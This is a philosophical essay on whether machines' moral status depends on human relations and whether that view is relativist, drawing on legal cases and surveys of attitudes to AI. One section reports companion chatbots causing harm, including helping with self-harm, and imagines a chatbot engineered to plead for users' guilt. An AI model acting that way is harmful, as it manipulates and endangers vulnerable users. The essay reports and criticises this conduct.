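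It isn't a serious fault in an account of moral status that humans do the judging. As Williams emphasised, people have no point of view except their own. A vet who examines a horse is also a human judge, but the horse's pain doesn't depend on her judgement. A defender of the sentience account can therefore say that human beings judge which animals matter without making them matter. On the relational account, human responses are part of what gives a being its standing, so in this respect it is more human-centred than the theories Gunkel criticises for being human-centred.

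Coeckelbergh accepts much of this. He says that human beings ascribe moral status, and that the status is not independent of how they see things. According to Barrow, he has also noticed a tension in Gunkel, who wants to avoid human domination but leaves humans to decide who has moral status. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer in their chapter that their approach works like a mirror. It makes people aware of their own part in assigning status, which helps them criticise those who have used that power to exclude others. This may well be true, but people could examine their part in assigning status without believing that their responses *create* it.

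Gunkel could also reply, following Levinas, that the other's demand comes before any decision of mine, so whether I am under an obligation is not up to me. He and Coeckelbergh write that we are already obligated to respond before we know what something is. But then a person who feels nothing when he looks at a robot may be failing to meet a demand that it really makes. To tell whether he is, we need to know why some things make such demands and others, such as the volleyball, only seem to. Gunkel cannot explain this difference by what the robot is like without giving up his starting point.

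Anna Puzio thinks the relational turn has not gone far enough. In 2024 she proposed an "eco-relational" approach, and in *From an Eco-Relational Approach to Ecologically Responsible Robot Ethics* (Puzio 2024) she argues that robot ethicists need to consider our relations with animals and technology more deeply. Gellers, in *Not Ecological Enough* (2024), credits her with showing how morally significant properties work in experience. But he objects that she concentrates on ethical concepts instead of starting from whole ethical systems, and that she misrepresents earlier relational work. He would extend moral consideration to machines based on their place in the wider environment and their importance to it.

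Gellers's proposal would make moral standing depend less on whether people find a machine appealing. It resembles Warren's principle that living things may have a stronger status because of their role in an ecosystem. But a thing can be important to an environment because it harms it. A data centre that drains a river greatly affects everything living downstream, but this gives nobody a reason to protect the data centre for its own sake.

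Suppose that robots are living together on the Moon long after the last human has died, and that one of them can feel pain. If moral standing requires a human to ascribe it, this robot has none. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could avoid that result by allowing that robots can also respond to one another and ascribe status. Their account would then no longer be centred on humans, but the robot's standing would still depend on how the others responded to it. If they all ignored it, it would be no better protected than an orphaned infant whose only claim to moral standing was that she was somebody's child.

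## Whether the relational account of machines is a form of relativism

If the moral standing of a robot on the Moon depends on how the other robots respond to it, it matters which robots' responses count. Half of them might treat it as a companion and the other half as a source of spare parts. People could disagree about a machine in the same way, and critics of the relational turn argue that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would then have to say that both sides are right.

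### The argument

Several philosophers have made this charge, among them Kęstutis Mosakas, Fabio Tollon and Kiasha Naidoo. Their versions differ, but the argument they share is roughly this:

1. How people relate to a machine fixes its moral standing.
2. Different people relate to the same machine in incompatible ways.
3. No standard independent of those relations ranks some of them above others.
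4. So incompatible judgements about the machine's standing can be equally correct.

Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, reduces the relational turn to the premise that if I feel responsibility towards a thing, it has moral status. He likes nice pencils and expects other people to treat them with care, so by this premise his pencils have moral status, which he finds close to absurd. He argues that a society of pencil-worshippers would not change the result. Its members could ask visitors to respect their customs, but could not expect them to conclude that pencils have moral status. Requiring that people *want*, on reflection, to feel responsible does not help either. Müller concludes that on this view nobody can respond to a machine wrongly, no society can make moral progress, and we could find out what has moral status by looking up what we had decided.

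Barrow reports a similar example from Tollon and Naidoo, who love books and treat them with respect, but don't infer that books deserve respect. Barrow himself argues that the relational account establishes only what reasons particular agents have, a point that Jaworska and Tannenbaum make about special relationships. He then infers that the account can't secure objective moral standards and "collapses into extreme meta-ethical relativism". This doesn't follow, and his example of a military robot can be used to show why.

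### Three readings of a robot's funeral

The soldiers who held a funeral for Boomer had served with it, and Barrow supposes that they grew attached to it partly because it had saved lives. He imagines an outsider remarking that Boomer was one of many just like it. If this outsider were a scrap dealer who had found the wreck and wanted to melt it down, the relational account could have three different implications for him.

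The relational account could say that only the soldiers have a reason to spare Boomer. A soldier who says "I have a reason to leave it alone" and a dealer who says "I have none" would then both be right. They would not contradict each other, just as two people don't when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not". As with a promise, anyone could see who has the reason and who lacks it. Barrow asks how a relational theorist could condemn a stranger who mistreats the family robot Jibo and has no relation to the robot or the family. On this reading, the theorist could not condemn the stranger for the robot's sake. This is the Martian objection again. It may be a serious problem for the account, but it doesn't make the account a form of relativism.

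Alternatively, the soldiers' attachment could give the dealer a reason too. Müller accepts something like this. He thinks it would be wrong to step on someone's teddy bear, religious symbol or football flag, because the owner has moral status and the act affects them. He calls this a "derived moral status" and compares it to the value of money. On this view, the dealer should leave the wreck alone and would be mistaken to deny it, but he would be sparing it for the soldiers' sake, as the surveyor spares the sacred grove for the villagers' sake.

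On a bolder version, the soldiers' attachment gives Boomer a standing of its own, which binds everyone. Müller's premise about responsibility, taken literally, is of this kind, because it gives moral status to anything I feel responsible for, without the qualification "for me". One soldier's devotion would then be enough to put the dealer under an obligation. To get two conflicting verdicts, we also need the converse premise, that a thing lacks moral status if a person does not feel responsible for it. Müller thinks it would be hard to accept the first premise without the converse, since our attitudes could then give robots moral status but never take it away. But that position is coherent, just as a club can let any member nominate a candidate without letting the other members' indifference cancel the nomination. The bolder version fails because it gives pencils moral status for everyone.

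On the third reading, "Boomer has moral standing" is true when a soldier says it and false when the dealer says it, and there is no further fact about which of them is right. Only this reading is relativist. Barrow moves from the first reading to this one when he says two people with conflicting relations to a machine could both ascribe status correctly. He also borrows a definition of relativism as the view that no moral judgement is objectively true or false. That definition is too broad, because it would include someone who thinks all moral judgements are false, or that they only express feelings. A relativist thinks many moral judgements are true, but only from some standpoint.

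### What Gunkel and Coeckelbergh are committed to

Gunkel's use of Levinas fits the first reading best. The demand in another's face is addressed to the person who meets it, so the soldiers could be under an obligation that someone who never met Boomer is not. But Gunkel also thinks that the roles robots play in human society should determine their standing. This fits the bolder version of the second reading, because a role can bind strangers. A visitor to a courtroom, for example, has to respect the judge's authority without knowing her. Gunkel also writes, in a passage that Barrow quotes, that moral standards are "socially constructed formations". This suggests the third reading, because it is about the standards themselves and not just what they require in different situations.

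Mosakas has suggested that a relational theorist might call moral status a mere construct, a name for the various subjective reasons and dispositions of different agents. Barrow replies that Gunkel can't mean this, because Gunkel asks whether robots *ought* to have rights and wants a real answer, even if it covers only particular robots. This seems right about Gunkel's aims, but it leaves open whether his theory lets him achieve them.

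The joint chapter by Gunkel and Coeckelbergh is no clearer. They write that we confer moral status according to "objectively observable, extrinsic social relationships". The dealer can observe that the soldiers were devoted to Boomer, so this sounds like a fact that is the same for everyone. But they also write that status depends on how a being stands in relation to *us* and how *we* decide to respond. If "us" means whoever is speaking, the account is relativist. If it means all of humanity, the account is not relativist, but it can't determine the status of a machine that people disagree about.

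Coeckelbergh comes closer to the third reading. In *Towards a social-relational approach*, he locates moral significance in the relation between subject and object, rather than in either one. A different observer stands in a different relation to the object, so its moral significance may differ too. Torrance (2014), in *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics*, describes a "social relationist" as someone who denies that moral status and consciousness are objective properties. If that description fits Coeckelbergh, the soldiers and the dealer cannot settle their dispute by learning more about Boomer. His later claim that moral status is a social fact still makes it depend on a standpoint, though that standpoint is now a community's practices rather than an individual's experience.

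The charge does not apply to every relational theory. In a note, Barrow limits his criticism to "euro-centric" versions and excludes those based on Ubuntu, the strand of African thought about community that Metz draws on. Metz would reject the argument's first premise because he thinks a being's status depends on the relationships it is capable of, whether or not anyone has formed one with it.

### Speakers, agents and cultures

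Relativists disagree about whose standards make a moral judgement true. Some say the speaker's, a view Sturgeon calls appraiser-relativism, and others say those of the agent whose conduct we are judging. In either case, the standards may be the person's own or those of their culture.

Suppose the dealer melts Boomer down. He and the soldiers come from a country where most people grant robots moral standing, but he thinks robots are only metal. A visitor from abroad agrees with him, as does nearly everyone in the visitor's country. Each of them considers the sentence "The dealer wronged Boomer." The table shows whether the sentence would be true.

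| Whose standards count | Said by a soldier | Said by the dealer | Said by the visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's own | True | False | False |
| The speaker's culture's | True | True | False |
| The agent's own | False | False | False |
| The agent's culture's | True | True | True |

Like the first reading of Boomer, the third row implies that the dealer did nothing wrong, but the explanations differ. On the first reading, the dealer has no reason to spare Boomer, whatever standards he accepts, because he has no tie to it. On agent relativism, he did nothing wrong because he rejects the standard, and the same would be true of a soldier who rejected it.

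In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Gilbert Harman argued that some moral judgments depend on both the speaker and the agent. When we say a person ought to do something, we assume that he shares with us an understanding that gives him a reason to do it. Harman imagined a contented employee of a murder syndicate who was brought up to despise everyone outside it. He thought it would be odd to say that this man ought not to kill his victim, although we could still call him an enemy and try to stop him. Similarly, the soldiers could be appalled by what happened to Boomer and still have no basis for saying that the visitor, if he had done it, ought to have acted differently.

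David Wong's version, in *Natural Moralities* (2006), is more restrictive. He thinks that more than one morality is true but that many are not. A true morality must make cooperation possible among creatures with human needs and help people live worthwhile lives, and people's acceptance of it must not depend on falsehoods. So a relativist need not say that anything goes, and Müller's phrase is unfair to a view like Wong's. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could accept such limits, but most of them concern what human beings need from one another. A society could meet its members' needs very well while hurting machines that feel, as long as nobody had to be deceived about the machines.

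Barrow's argument is mainly about individuals, since he imagines each relational theorist with a private perception of the robot. The charge of relativism is more plausible in the second row, where cultures set the standard. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's replies answer the charge of individual relativism much better than the charge of cultural relativism.

### Cooperation and pluralism

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say their critics rely on a limited and culturally specific idea of what "relative" means. According to Barrow, Gunkel points to physics, where the word has no bad associations. But physicists who measure a train's speed from different frames of reference can work out what the others will measure, and they all agree on some quantities, such as the speed of light in a vacuum. For the comparison to work, Gunkel would need a rule for deriving the dealer's verdict from the soldiers', or a fact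 about Boomer that both the soldiers and the dealer had to accept.

The first positive proposal comes from Robert Scott, a scholar of rhetoric who wrote in 1967 that a society can be relativist and still have standards, but that its people have to establish them "cooperatively" and renew them repeatedly. This describes fairly well how a regiment might adopt a rule that nobody strips a damaged robot for parts until its team has said goodbye to it. A second regiment, cooperating just as well, might decide to strip its robots at once. Scott's definition fits both regiments and gives us no way to choose between their rules.

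If "cooperatively" means that every society ought to set its standards by cooperation, including societies that would rather leave it to a dictator, then at least one standard holds independently of what people have agreed. The relational theorist could then reject the argument's third premise, but would have to explain where this standard comes from. This standard would also give little guidance about the beings whose status is in dispute, because a machine that could feel but not speak would have no part in the discussion.

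Charles Ess's ethical pluralism is more promising. Ess places it between absolutism and relativism, because it combines shared norms with different ways of interpreting and applying them. Two peoples may agree that they should honour their dead, though one buries them and the other burns them, and each can recognise the other's practice as a way of honouring the dead. A third people who threw their dead on a rubbish heap out of contempt would be breaking the norm, so this pluralism doesn't permit everything.

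According to Barrow, Mosakas replies that Gunkel isn't entitled to this position. Pluralists usually accept several basic moral values, whereas Gunkel denies that we have any moral criteria before we enter into relations. Mosakas adds that Gunkel mostly cites other writers on pluralism without showing how it applies to his own view, and that he offers no principle for deciding which standards have more authority. Barrow argues from this that if Gunkel supplies such a principle, he accepts the kind of fixed criterion he set out to avoid, and if he doesn't, he is still a relativist.

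The rejoinder doesn't quite fit Ess, who describes shared norms applied in different ways rather than a plurality of basic values. But it can be adapted. Suppose the shared norm is "don't be cruel to anything that can suffer". Cultures could interpret cruelty differently, but the norm depends on a property, the capacity to suffer, and Gunkel wanted to avoid starting from properties. Suppose instead that the norm is "respond responsibly to others", and each culture decides who counts as an other. Then cultures that include robots and cultures that exclude them both comply, but so do cultures that exclude foreigners. Ess's pluralism allows cultures to differ in how they treat those who count, but it can't answer the charge of relativism if they can also differ over who counts.

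### A reformer and a social fact

A banknote is worth ten pounds because of how people use it, and examining the paper wouldn't reveal its value. A shopper who thinks it is worthless is still wrong. If moral status is a social fact, as Coeckelbergh thinks, it is similarly stable. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh write that within a given society, it doesn't depend on what individuals believe or want. A community's language also limits what its members can intelligibly say about moral status.

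This is a good answer to the first row of the table. The dealer lives among people who grant robots standing, so he is wrong about Boomer just as the shopper is wrong about the banknote. Likewise, one man's fondness for his pencils gives them no status. But Müller meant his society of pencil-worshippers to block this answer, and he adds a more troubling case. If a society thought that red-haired women lacked moral status, we would not conclude that it was right.

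Suppose a reformer grows up in that society and tells her neighbours that red-haired women matter as much as anybody. If moral status is a social fact, her claim is false, just as it would be false to say that a currency the state has withdrawn is still legal tender. The point about language makes her position worse, because if only some statements about moral status make sense in her community, hers may not even be intelligible.

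Coeckelbergh could say that the reformer is trying to create a fact rather than report one, like the leaders of an independence movement who say "we are a free nation" before any government agrees. Reformers do speak this way. But her neighbours will ask why they should join in, and she will want to answer that red-haired women already matter, and that they think and suffer like everyone else. On the social-fact view, the first answer is false until she has won. The second is true, but on that view it's hard to see why it should be a reason for people whose practices give it no weight.

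Like Diamond's critic of a slave society, she could appeal to responses that her neighbours suppress, and Coeckelbergh could welcome that. But most of us think she would be right even in a society that had no such responses.

He could also appeal to pragmatism, as the joint chapter does. The chapter describes moral status as a problem that people have to resolve in a social situation, and denies that it belongs to an eternal realm of values. But the reformer's neighbours may feel that they have no problem. Their arrangements run smoothly, and the only people who suffer from them are people who do not count in their society's view. If their suffering makes the situation a problem, it matters before anybody has conferred a status on them.

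Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that their view allows them to criticise exclusion and abuse carried out in the name of moral fundamentalism. They can show a society that it has mistaken its conventions for eternal truths. But this criticism would not apply to a society that admitted its treatment of red-haired women was only a convention and continued it anyway.

Relational theorists often claim as an advantage that they can explain how moral concern has widened over time. Barrow quotes Tollon and Naidoo's reply that we can accept changing standards, but not when the change rests on "epistemically frail terms". The reformer needs more than an explanation of the change. If she succeeds, her grandchildren will say that the old society was wrong about red-haired women. A cultural relativist can agree that it was wrong by the grandchildren's standards, but must add that it was equally right by its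 own.

### Laws that disagree about machines

States have begun to legislate on the legal status of AI systems. In 2024, Utah enacted House Bill 249, which forbids government bodies in the state to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, animals, plants or bodies of water. New Zealand had already made the Whanganui River a legal person, so one legal system can give a river a status that another rules out. The two positions don't contradict each other, because legal personhood is always personhood under a particular body of law.

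Müller sets legal personhood aside because he thinks it has no bearing on which things have moral status. Utah, for example, denies legal personhood to dogs but punishes people for being cruel to them. A state may likewise have good reasons for refusing to let a machine own property or stand trial, even if it would be wrong to hurt the machine.

House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient as well as rule out legal personhood for them. Suppose Ohio passed it and a neighbouring state declared the same systems sentient. If a lorry carried a running server across the state line, the system's legal status would change, just as the speed limit may. Whether the system can feel would not change, so one of the two declarations would be false in both states.

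Coeckelbergh needn't say that a legislature can settle moral status by itself. But if the practices of the two populations differ as much as their laws, and moral status is a social fact, then the system gains or loses moral status when it is moved from one population to the other. A company that wanted to run a painful experiment on it could move the server instead of justifying the experiment to anyone.

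### Perspectives

In the last defence, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, who works on Amerindian thought. He says that perspectivism is better called relationalism, because the truth about what is relative lies in the relation, and that it doesn't affirm "the relativity of truth". They also cite the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, who calls perspectivism the antidote to relativism. On her account, it respects the viewpoints of people in different bodies and places, which reflect differences in power and quality of experience.

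Viveiros de Castro's distinction is real. "The church is on the left" may be true for a woman walking north and false for a man walking south, but "the church is to the left of someone walking north" is true for both. Once we state the relation, the relativity disappears. We can do the same with Boomer. "Boomer matters to these soldiers" is true whoever says it, and the dealer can accept it without changing his mind about anything.

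But for the same reason, perspectivism doesn't settle whether the dealer may melt the robot down. The dispute starts from the fact that Boomer matters to the soldiers and not to him. If the relational theorist says that he may, the account gives only the soldiers a reason to spare Boomer, as on the first reading. To say that he may not, the theorist needs a principle about what one person's relation to a machine requires of other people, and perspectivism doesn't supply one.

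Braidotti's version might avoid relativism, since it calls for respecting other viewpoints. If everyone ought to do this, even people who would rather not, the norm is shared rather than relative. We would then have to listen to the red-haired women, which would be a large improvement on the social-fact defence. But whether a machine has a viewpoint seems to depend on whether it has experiences, and our viewpoints don't affect that. So respect for viewpoints looks like a rule that applies to every being with a certain property.

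Gunkel and Coeckelbergh conclude that we cannot escape our differences by reaching some transcendental vantage point, and must learn to take responsibility for them. One can agree, as Williams would have, and still think that some people judge better than others from where they stand. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also say that their view complicates the simple opposition between relativism and absolutism. That opposition was always too simple, since moral particularists reject fixed principles and need not be relativists. But the argument against Gunkel and Coeckelbergh needs only the claim that nothing outside our relations makes some relations better guides than others, so it doesn't assume absolutism.

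### Machines designed to win a response

The soldiers and the dealer formed their own attitudes to Boomer, but many people now meet machines whose makers have worked hard to shape people's attitudes to them. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) argues that this is a problem for the relational turn. People often make mistakes about whom they owe moral concern, and social AI makes such mistakes more likely because its designers mean it to evoke moral responses. It displays traits and imitates forms of interaction that we would rightly take seriously in a person or an animal.

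Pasandi and Pasandi give some evidence that such relations can do serious harm. They cite a 2025 study of 35,390 conversation excerpts, in which Zhang and colleagues identified six kinds of harmful behaviour by companion AI, including help with self-harm. They also mention a family that sued Character.ai in 2024 after the death of a fourteen-year-old, which had been linked to long use of a chatbot. James Muldoon and Jul Parke call such products "cruel companionship" because they promise intimacy while their structure rules out genuine reciprocity.

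None of this shows that the chatbots lack moral status, but it does show that a person's sense of being in a close relationship with one is poor evidence about what the chatbot itself is like. On a properties approach, we would try to correct for the design, as a buyer discounts what a salesman tells her. A relational theorist can't discount the feeling so easily if the person's response is part of what gives the machine its standing. Suppose a company updates its chatbot to plead when users try to close the window, and millions of them begin to feel guilty. On the social-fact view, the company may have given its product a moral status, provided the habit spreads and lasts, and a later update that made the chatbot curt might take that status away.

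*Dangerous liaisons* also discusses human beings. Some philosophers extend the relational turn to people, holding that our moral status comes from the interactions and practices through which we learn to respect and value one another, not from typically human capacities. This view would obviously appeal to anyone who worries about people with severe cognitive impairments. But the practices could change. A widower's children, for example, might stop ringing him every evening and talk to their chatbots instead. They would be neglecting him, and we would say that they were failing to give him what he is owed. If this kind of change became general, and human status did come from such practices, it would be less clear that he was still owed it.

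According to the paper, we can't take the moral appearance of our dealings with social AI at face value, so we need further normative grounds to distinguish the relations in which we ascribe moral status properly from those in which we don't. The paper does not conclude that relations are irrelevant.

### Counting only good relations

The natural repair is to say that only good relations confer moral standing. This would exclude the case of the chatbot that pleads for attention, and might exclude that of the society that despises red-haired women. But it requires dropping the argument's third premise, so the conclusion no longer follows. Moral standing would then depend on what makes a relation good.

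If a relation is good when the people in it, or their society, approve of it, the relativism remains, but it now applies to judgements about relations instead of judgements about machines. The despisers approve of their own practice, and the chatbot's users may be delighted with theirs.

Another possibility is that a relation is good when it benefits the people in it. A Paro robot that comforts a lonely woman in a nursing home would pass this test, and the staff would have a reason not to take it away. But that reason concerns her, so it supports what Müller calls derived moral status, and it would disappear if she stopped enjoying the robot's company.

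Muldoon and Parke's complaint suggests that a good relation is reciprocal. This standard isn't relative, since the chatbot either can return its user's concern or cannot. But it makes the machine's capacities decisive, and it counts against infants, who matter no less for taking far more than they give.

A more political standard draws on Hannah Arendt and Michel Foucault, who distinguished power from violence. I exercise power over you when I try to control what you do but you could still resist. When you can't resist, the relation becomes violent, and we can condemn it even if it seems normal to everyone involved. This standard helps with the reformer's society, where a majority may have left the women no way to object. It helps less with machines. A Paro, like an umbrella, can't resist being put in a cupboard. We would call that violence only if it prevented something the Paro wanted or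 could want, and then we would again have to ask what the Paro is like.

A good standard need not lead back to the machine's intrinsic properties, though these attempts may suggest that it must. The principle "Anyone who makes a being dependent on him must look after it" is about a relation, but it applies to every agent who has done so, and if it is true, it is true whether or not the agent's culture accepts it. Palmer's view of what a farmer owes his horse rests on a similar principle. An account of machines built on such principles would be relational without being relativist. It would need at least one moral claim that our responses do not create, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh seem unwilling to make one. It would also need a criterion for what sort of being can be a dependant, since a car depends on its owner for oil and we don't think he wrongs it by letting the engine seize.

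The same difficulty arises for Boomer. The best reason to think the soldiers' relation to it was good is that it had saved their friends' lives and they were grateful. But people are usually grateful to a rescuer because she meant to help and had something to lose. A soldier who learned that his rescuer had only tripped and knocked him out of the line of fire would be glad it happened but wouldn't owe her much thanks. If Boomer intended nothing and risked nothing, the soldiers were lucky to have had it, and whatever they owed for the rescue they probably owed to the people who built it and sent it ahead of them.

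## How far people agree in their responses to machines

If a machine's moral status is a social fact, it exists only where enough people treat the machine in roughly the same way. Similarly, a banknote keeps its value if a few shops refuse it, but not if half the shops in the country do. It is unclear how many people would be enough in the case of a machine. Surveys and experiments can give some idea of how much people agree now, and of what they respond to when they show concern for a machine.

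### Legal rights for AI

In June 2026, a polling firm asked American voters whether AI should ever have legal rights. According to a news report, The Lion's *Poll* (2026), the firm surveyed 2,585 people. Of the registered voters, 77% thought that people should always treat AI as a tool under human control, 11% thought that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12% weren't sure. Answers barely differed by party. They differed more by age and race, but only 21% of people under 30 and 24% of Black respondents favoured eligibility.

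People can refuse a being legal personhood and still think it wrong to hurt it, as with dogs in Utah. If moral status instead followed opinions about the law, American practice would look fairly settled, and a man who thought his chatbot deserved rights would be mistaken. Some of the 77% may also want AI to stay under human control and think it would be wrong to hurt a system that could feel, but neither of the poll's two main answers expressed both views.

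### Choosing between two artificial beings

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment on moral consideration. In a conjoint experiment, people repeatedly choose between options that differ in several features, such as phones with different prices, screens and batteries, and researchers use the choices to work out how much each feature counts. In this study, 1,163 people in the United States read descriptions of two artificial beings and chose which it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each person made 13 such choices. The descriptions covered seven of eleven features, whose levels varied at random.

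All eleven features affected which beings participants chose. The table shows how many percentage points more often they chose a being when it had the feature "to a great extent" than when it did not have it at all, unless otherwise noted.

| Feature | Increase |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions in others | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
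| Has a human-like body (compared with no body) | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence (compared with "somewhat") | 8.4 |
| Exists for companionship (compared with three other purposes) | 8.2 to 11.5 |

Many neighbouring rows, including the top two, are too close to rank. But moral judgement, which resembles Rawls's sense of justice, counted about twice as much as avoiding damage, which is probably the nearest thing on the list to a sign of pain. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat and grant it moral consideration only if it seems to mean well. If that is right, the participants were using a poor guide to which beings we can wrong, because a bad-tempered dog feels a kick as much as a friendly one does.

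The experiment gives less evidence about how far people agree. Participants had to pick one of the two beings even if they thought harming either was no worse than damaging an ordinary object. The figures are also averages, so an effect of 22 points could come from a slight preference in nearly everyone or a strong one in a minority. Ladak and colleagues add that the choices were hypothetical and that the sample did not represent the American population. Some participants might also have been comparing actions, such as kicking a robot and deleting a program. But when the researchers asked 20 new people to explain their choices, most gave reasons about the AIs themselves.

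### Signs of feeling

Pasandi and Pasandi cite this experiment as direct support for their relational approach. They think it suggests that the public already judges AI by relational and behavioural cues rather than by verified consciousness. They also list autonomy among the four features that drive people's concern, although Ladak and colleagues put it in their weakest group.

A more serious problem is that participants could not choose a being because it was conscious. Ladak and colleagues deliberately wrote "expresses emotions" rather than "feels emotions", because some people think that no machine could feel anything. Participants who thought machines could feel could infer the feelings from the behaviour, but the results can't show whether participants would have preferred consciousness to the features they were offered.

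Most of the features aren't relational in the relevant sense either, since an exact duplicate of a machine would have the same body and express emotions just as readily. The clearest relational feature on the list, the being's purpose in society, had one of the smaller effects. It counts as relational because two identical machines could have different jobs.

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) comes closer to the question because it compares how much mind people see in 14 AI entities with how much they think the entities matter. Psychologists separate perceived *experience*, such as the capacity for pain and fear, from perceived *agency*, such as planning and self-control. *Moral patiency* means being something that others can treat rightly or wrongly. In this study, perceived experience had more than twice the effect of perceived agency on perceived moral patiency, and its effect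 was stronger for AI than for other entities.

This correlation looks like good evidence that people who care about a machine are looking for an intrinsic property, but it could also arise if people respond first and cite properties afterwards, as Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think. Someone who has grown fond of a robot might credit it with feelings to make sense of the fondness.

One could test this by showing people a robot that whimpers when someone drops it, then telling them that the whimper is a recording on a timer. If their concern faded, they had probably taken the whimper as a sign of pain. If it didn't, the whimper itself or their attachment to the robot was enough to sustain it. Ladak and colleagues never told participants that a cue was misleading, so their experiment can't separate these possibilities. In their small follow-up, almost half the participants said they had chosen AIs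 that seemed more human, but "more human" could mean having a humanlike mind or just looking like us.

Coeckelbergh could accept either result, since he allows that properties matter as they appear to people. But those whose concern faded would disagree with him about why the whimper had mattered. They would think they had been mistaken about the robot, though the experiment couldn't show whether they were right.

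### Stories about a robot called Ray

In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks (2021) showed 442 US residents a short video of a robot called Ray. Some saw a robot with a human face, others a six-legged, spider-like one, and others a one-eyed machine that couldn't move about. Each participant then wrote brief stories in which somebody treated Ray in a way Banks had specified, such as with care, loyalty or oppression.

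The stories are often detailed. Characters ask Ray how its day is going, stand up for it in a queue, or sell its parts for scrap. In one story, Ray arrives at a deli in a party of four, and the hostess asks whether they mean three. Some participants applied ideas about machines, such as that it would be unfair to break the terms of Ray's warranty. Banks found that the characters who treat Ray well usually play down the difference between robots and people, while those who treat it badly insist on it. This is close to Diamond's remark that we give pets part of the character of a person.

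We can't infer from the stories how many participants thought that Ray mattered, because Banks asked them to imagine Ray being treated rightly or wrongly and left out answers that rejected the whole idea. A participant could describe Ray being mistreated without believing that Ray mattered. Banks distinguishes whether people *perceive* a robot as an object of moral concern from whether it can or should be one, and she studies only the first.

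In *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, Banks (2025) reexamined the stories and found that the robot's shape made little difference to them. A human-like body had a large effect in the conjoint experiment, but the studies' designs may explain this apparent conflict. Ladak and colleagues' participants compared two descriptions side by side, while each of Banks's participants saw a single robot and was told how the characters should treat it.

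Questionnaires have a different weakness. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024) lists 18 statements that Banks and a colleague developed to measure how far people think a robot warrants moral consideration. They include "This robot should be respected" and a statement that it should be "engaged in conversation". A nurse might agree with the second statement only because talking to a Paro cheers up the woman who owns it. Her answer would raise Paro's score even though her concern was for the woman.

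### Looking at a machine's pictures

If social encounters give machines their standing, we might expect dealing with a machine to change the standing people give it. Lima, Zhunis and colleagues tested this with an image generator in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (2021). The generator was much more limited than today's chatbots, and participants couldn't talk to it.

In the first study, 140 people put a price on ten of the system's pictures and rated its mind on a scale from 0 to 4. Some rated its mind before seeing the pictures and others afterwards. The average rating for experience was 0.25 before and 0.42 after, a difference that could well be due to chance. Those who had already seen the pictures did credit the system with slightly more ability to create and experience art, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for how highly each person had valued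 the pictures.

The second study, with 263 people, drew on Coeckelbergh's suggestion that a machine might gain indirect standing because people value it. After pricing each picture, participants saw what others had supposedly thought it was worth. For some groups, the researchers had made these figures three times too high or too low. Inflated figures led people to raise their own prices but had no significant effect on how far they agreed with statements such as that the system "deserves protection". Average agreement with these statements across all groups was 1.17 out of 4.

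This is weak evidence against the relational turn. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that looking at pictures may be a much weaker stimulus than the social encounters Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have in mind. People can also pay a great deal for a painting without thinking any better of the painter. The first study was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. And Gunkel claims that an encounter can put someone under an obligation, which it might do even if the person didn't notice.

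Lima and colleagues also found an effect in the opposite direction. People who first answered questions about the system's mind valued its pictures at $2,149 on average, compared with $3,244 for those who priced them first. The researchers conclude that beliefs about what a machine is like may affect how people relate to it, so relational and property-based views could be intertwined. That is plausible, but the finding concerns prices, and the second study did not clearly repeat it.

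Contact with a machine can also make people warier of it. *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Malecki et al., 2025) mentions a study in which exposure to a text attributed to ChatGPT made people more likely to see the chatbot as a threat.

### Frequent users and other countries

Someone who has talked to a chatbot every night for a year may respond to it very differently from someone who has looked at ten pictures. Ladak and colleagues cite research on the companion chatbot Replika, in which users felt guilty for causing its "death" by deleting the app, or for being unable to give it enough emotional support. Most of Banks's participants, by contrast, had hardly any experience with social robots. Their average rating of that experience was 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 7.

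*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* also reports that familiarity with AI is associated with perceived moral patiency, even after allowing for how much agency and experience people see in the entities. Two people who agree about what a machine can feel might therefore still disagree about how much the machine matters morally, and their familiarity with AI would help predict the difference. People's moral views may also affect whether they choose to use AI, so the association doesn't show that using AI changes those views.

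These studies do not compare countries. Ladak, Lima, Banks and the pollsters all questioned people in the United States, so their results cannot show whether whole societies have opposed practices, as the charge of cultural relativism assumes. The results do show that Americans of different ages answer differently, but even the youngest voters in the 2026 poll mostly did not favour legal rights. Banks also warns that her results date from late 2020, about two years before ChatGPT appeared.

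### From disagreement to relativism

If a later survey found that people in two countries disagreed sharply about the same companion robot, they might be disagreeing only about whether it could feel, as two vets might disagree about whether a sedated horse can feel. In that case, one side would be wrong about the robot.

A moral disagreement about a robot would remain even if people agreed about what it felt. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter tried to isolate something like this kind of disagreement by asking American adults about AI that they were to assume was sentient. Only about a third were likely to endorse legal personhood and standing for it. Some of the others may have had practical worries about the courts, but some probably thought that a machine's feelings matter less than ours.

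Even a purely moral disagreement doesn't establish relativism, which also claims that neither side is mistaken. Historians who have read every surviving document may still disagree about why a war began, and we don't infer that each of them is right by his own standards. A relativist can argue that some moral disagreements would survive full information and careful thought, and that the best explanation is that no single answer is correct. Quick answers to an online survey are poor evidence for the first claim, and half of Ladak and colleagues' participants finished all 13 choices and the other questions in under nine minutes.

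The social-fact view also makes the inference harder. If a society were evenly divided about a machine, the view would imply that the machine had no settled status there yet, not that both halves were right. Two conflicting judgements could both be correct only if people broadly agreed within each of two societies and the two societies disagreed with each other.

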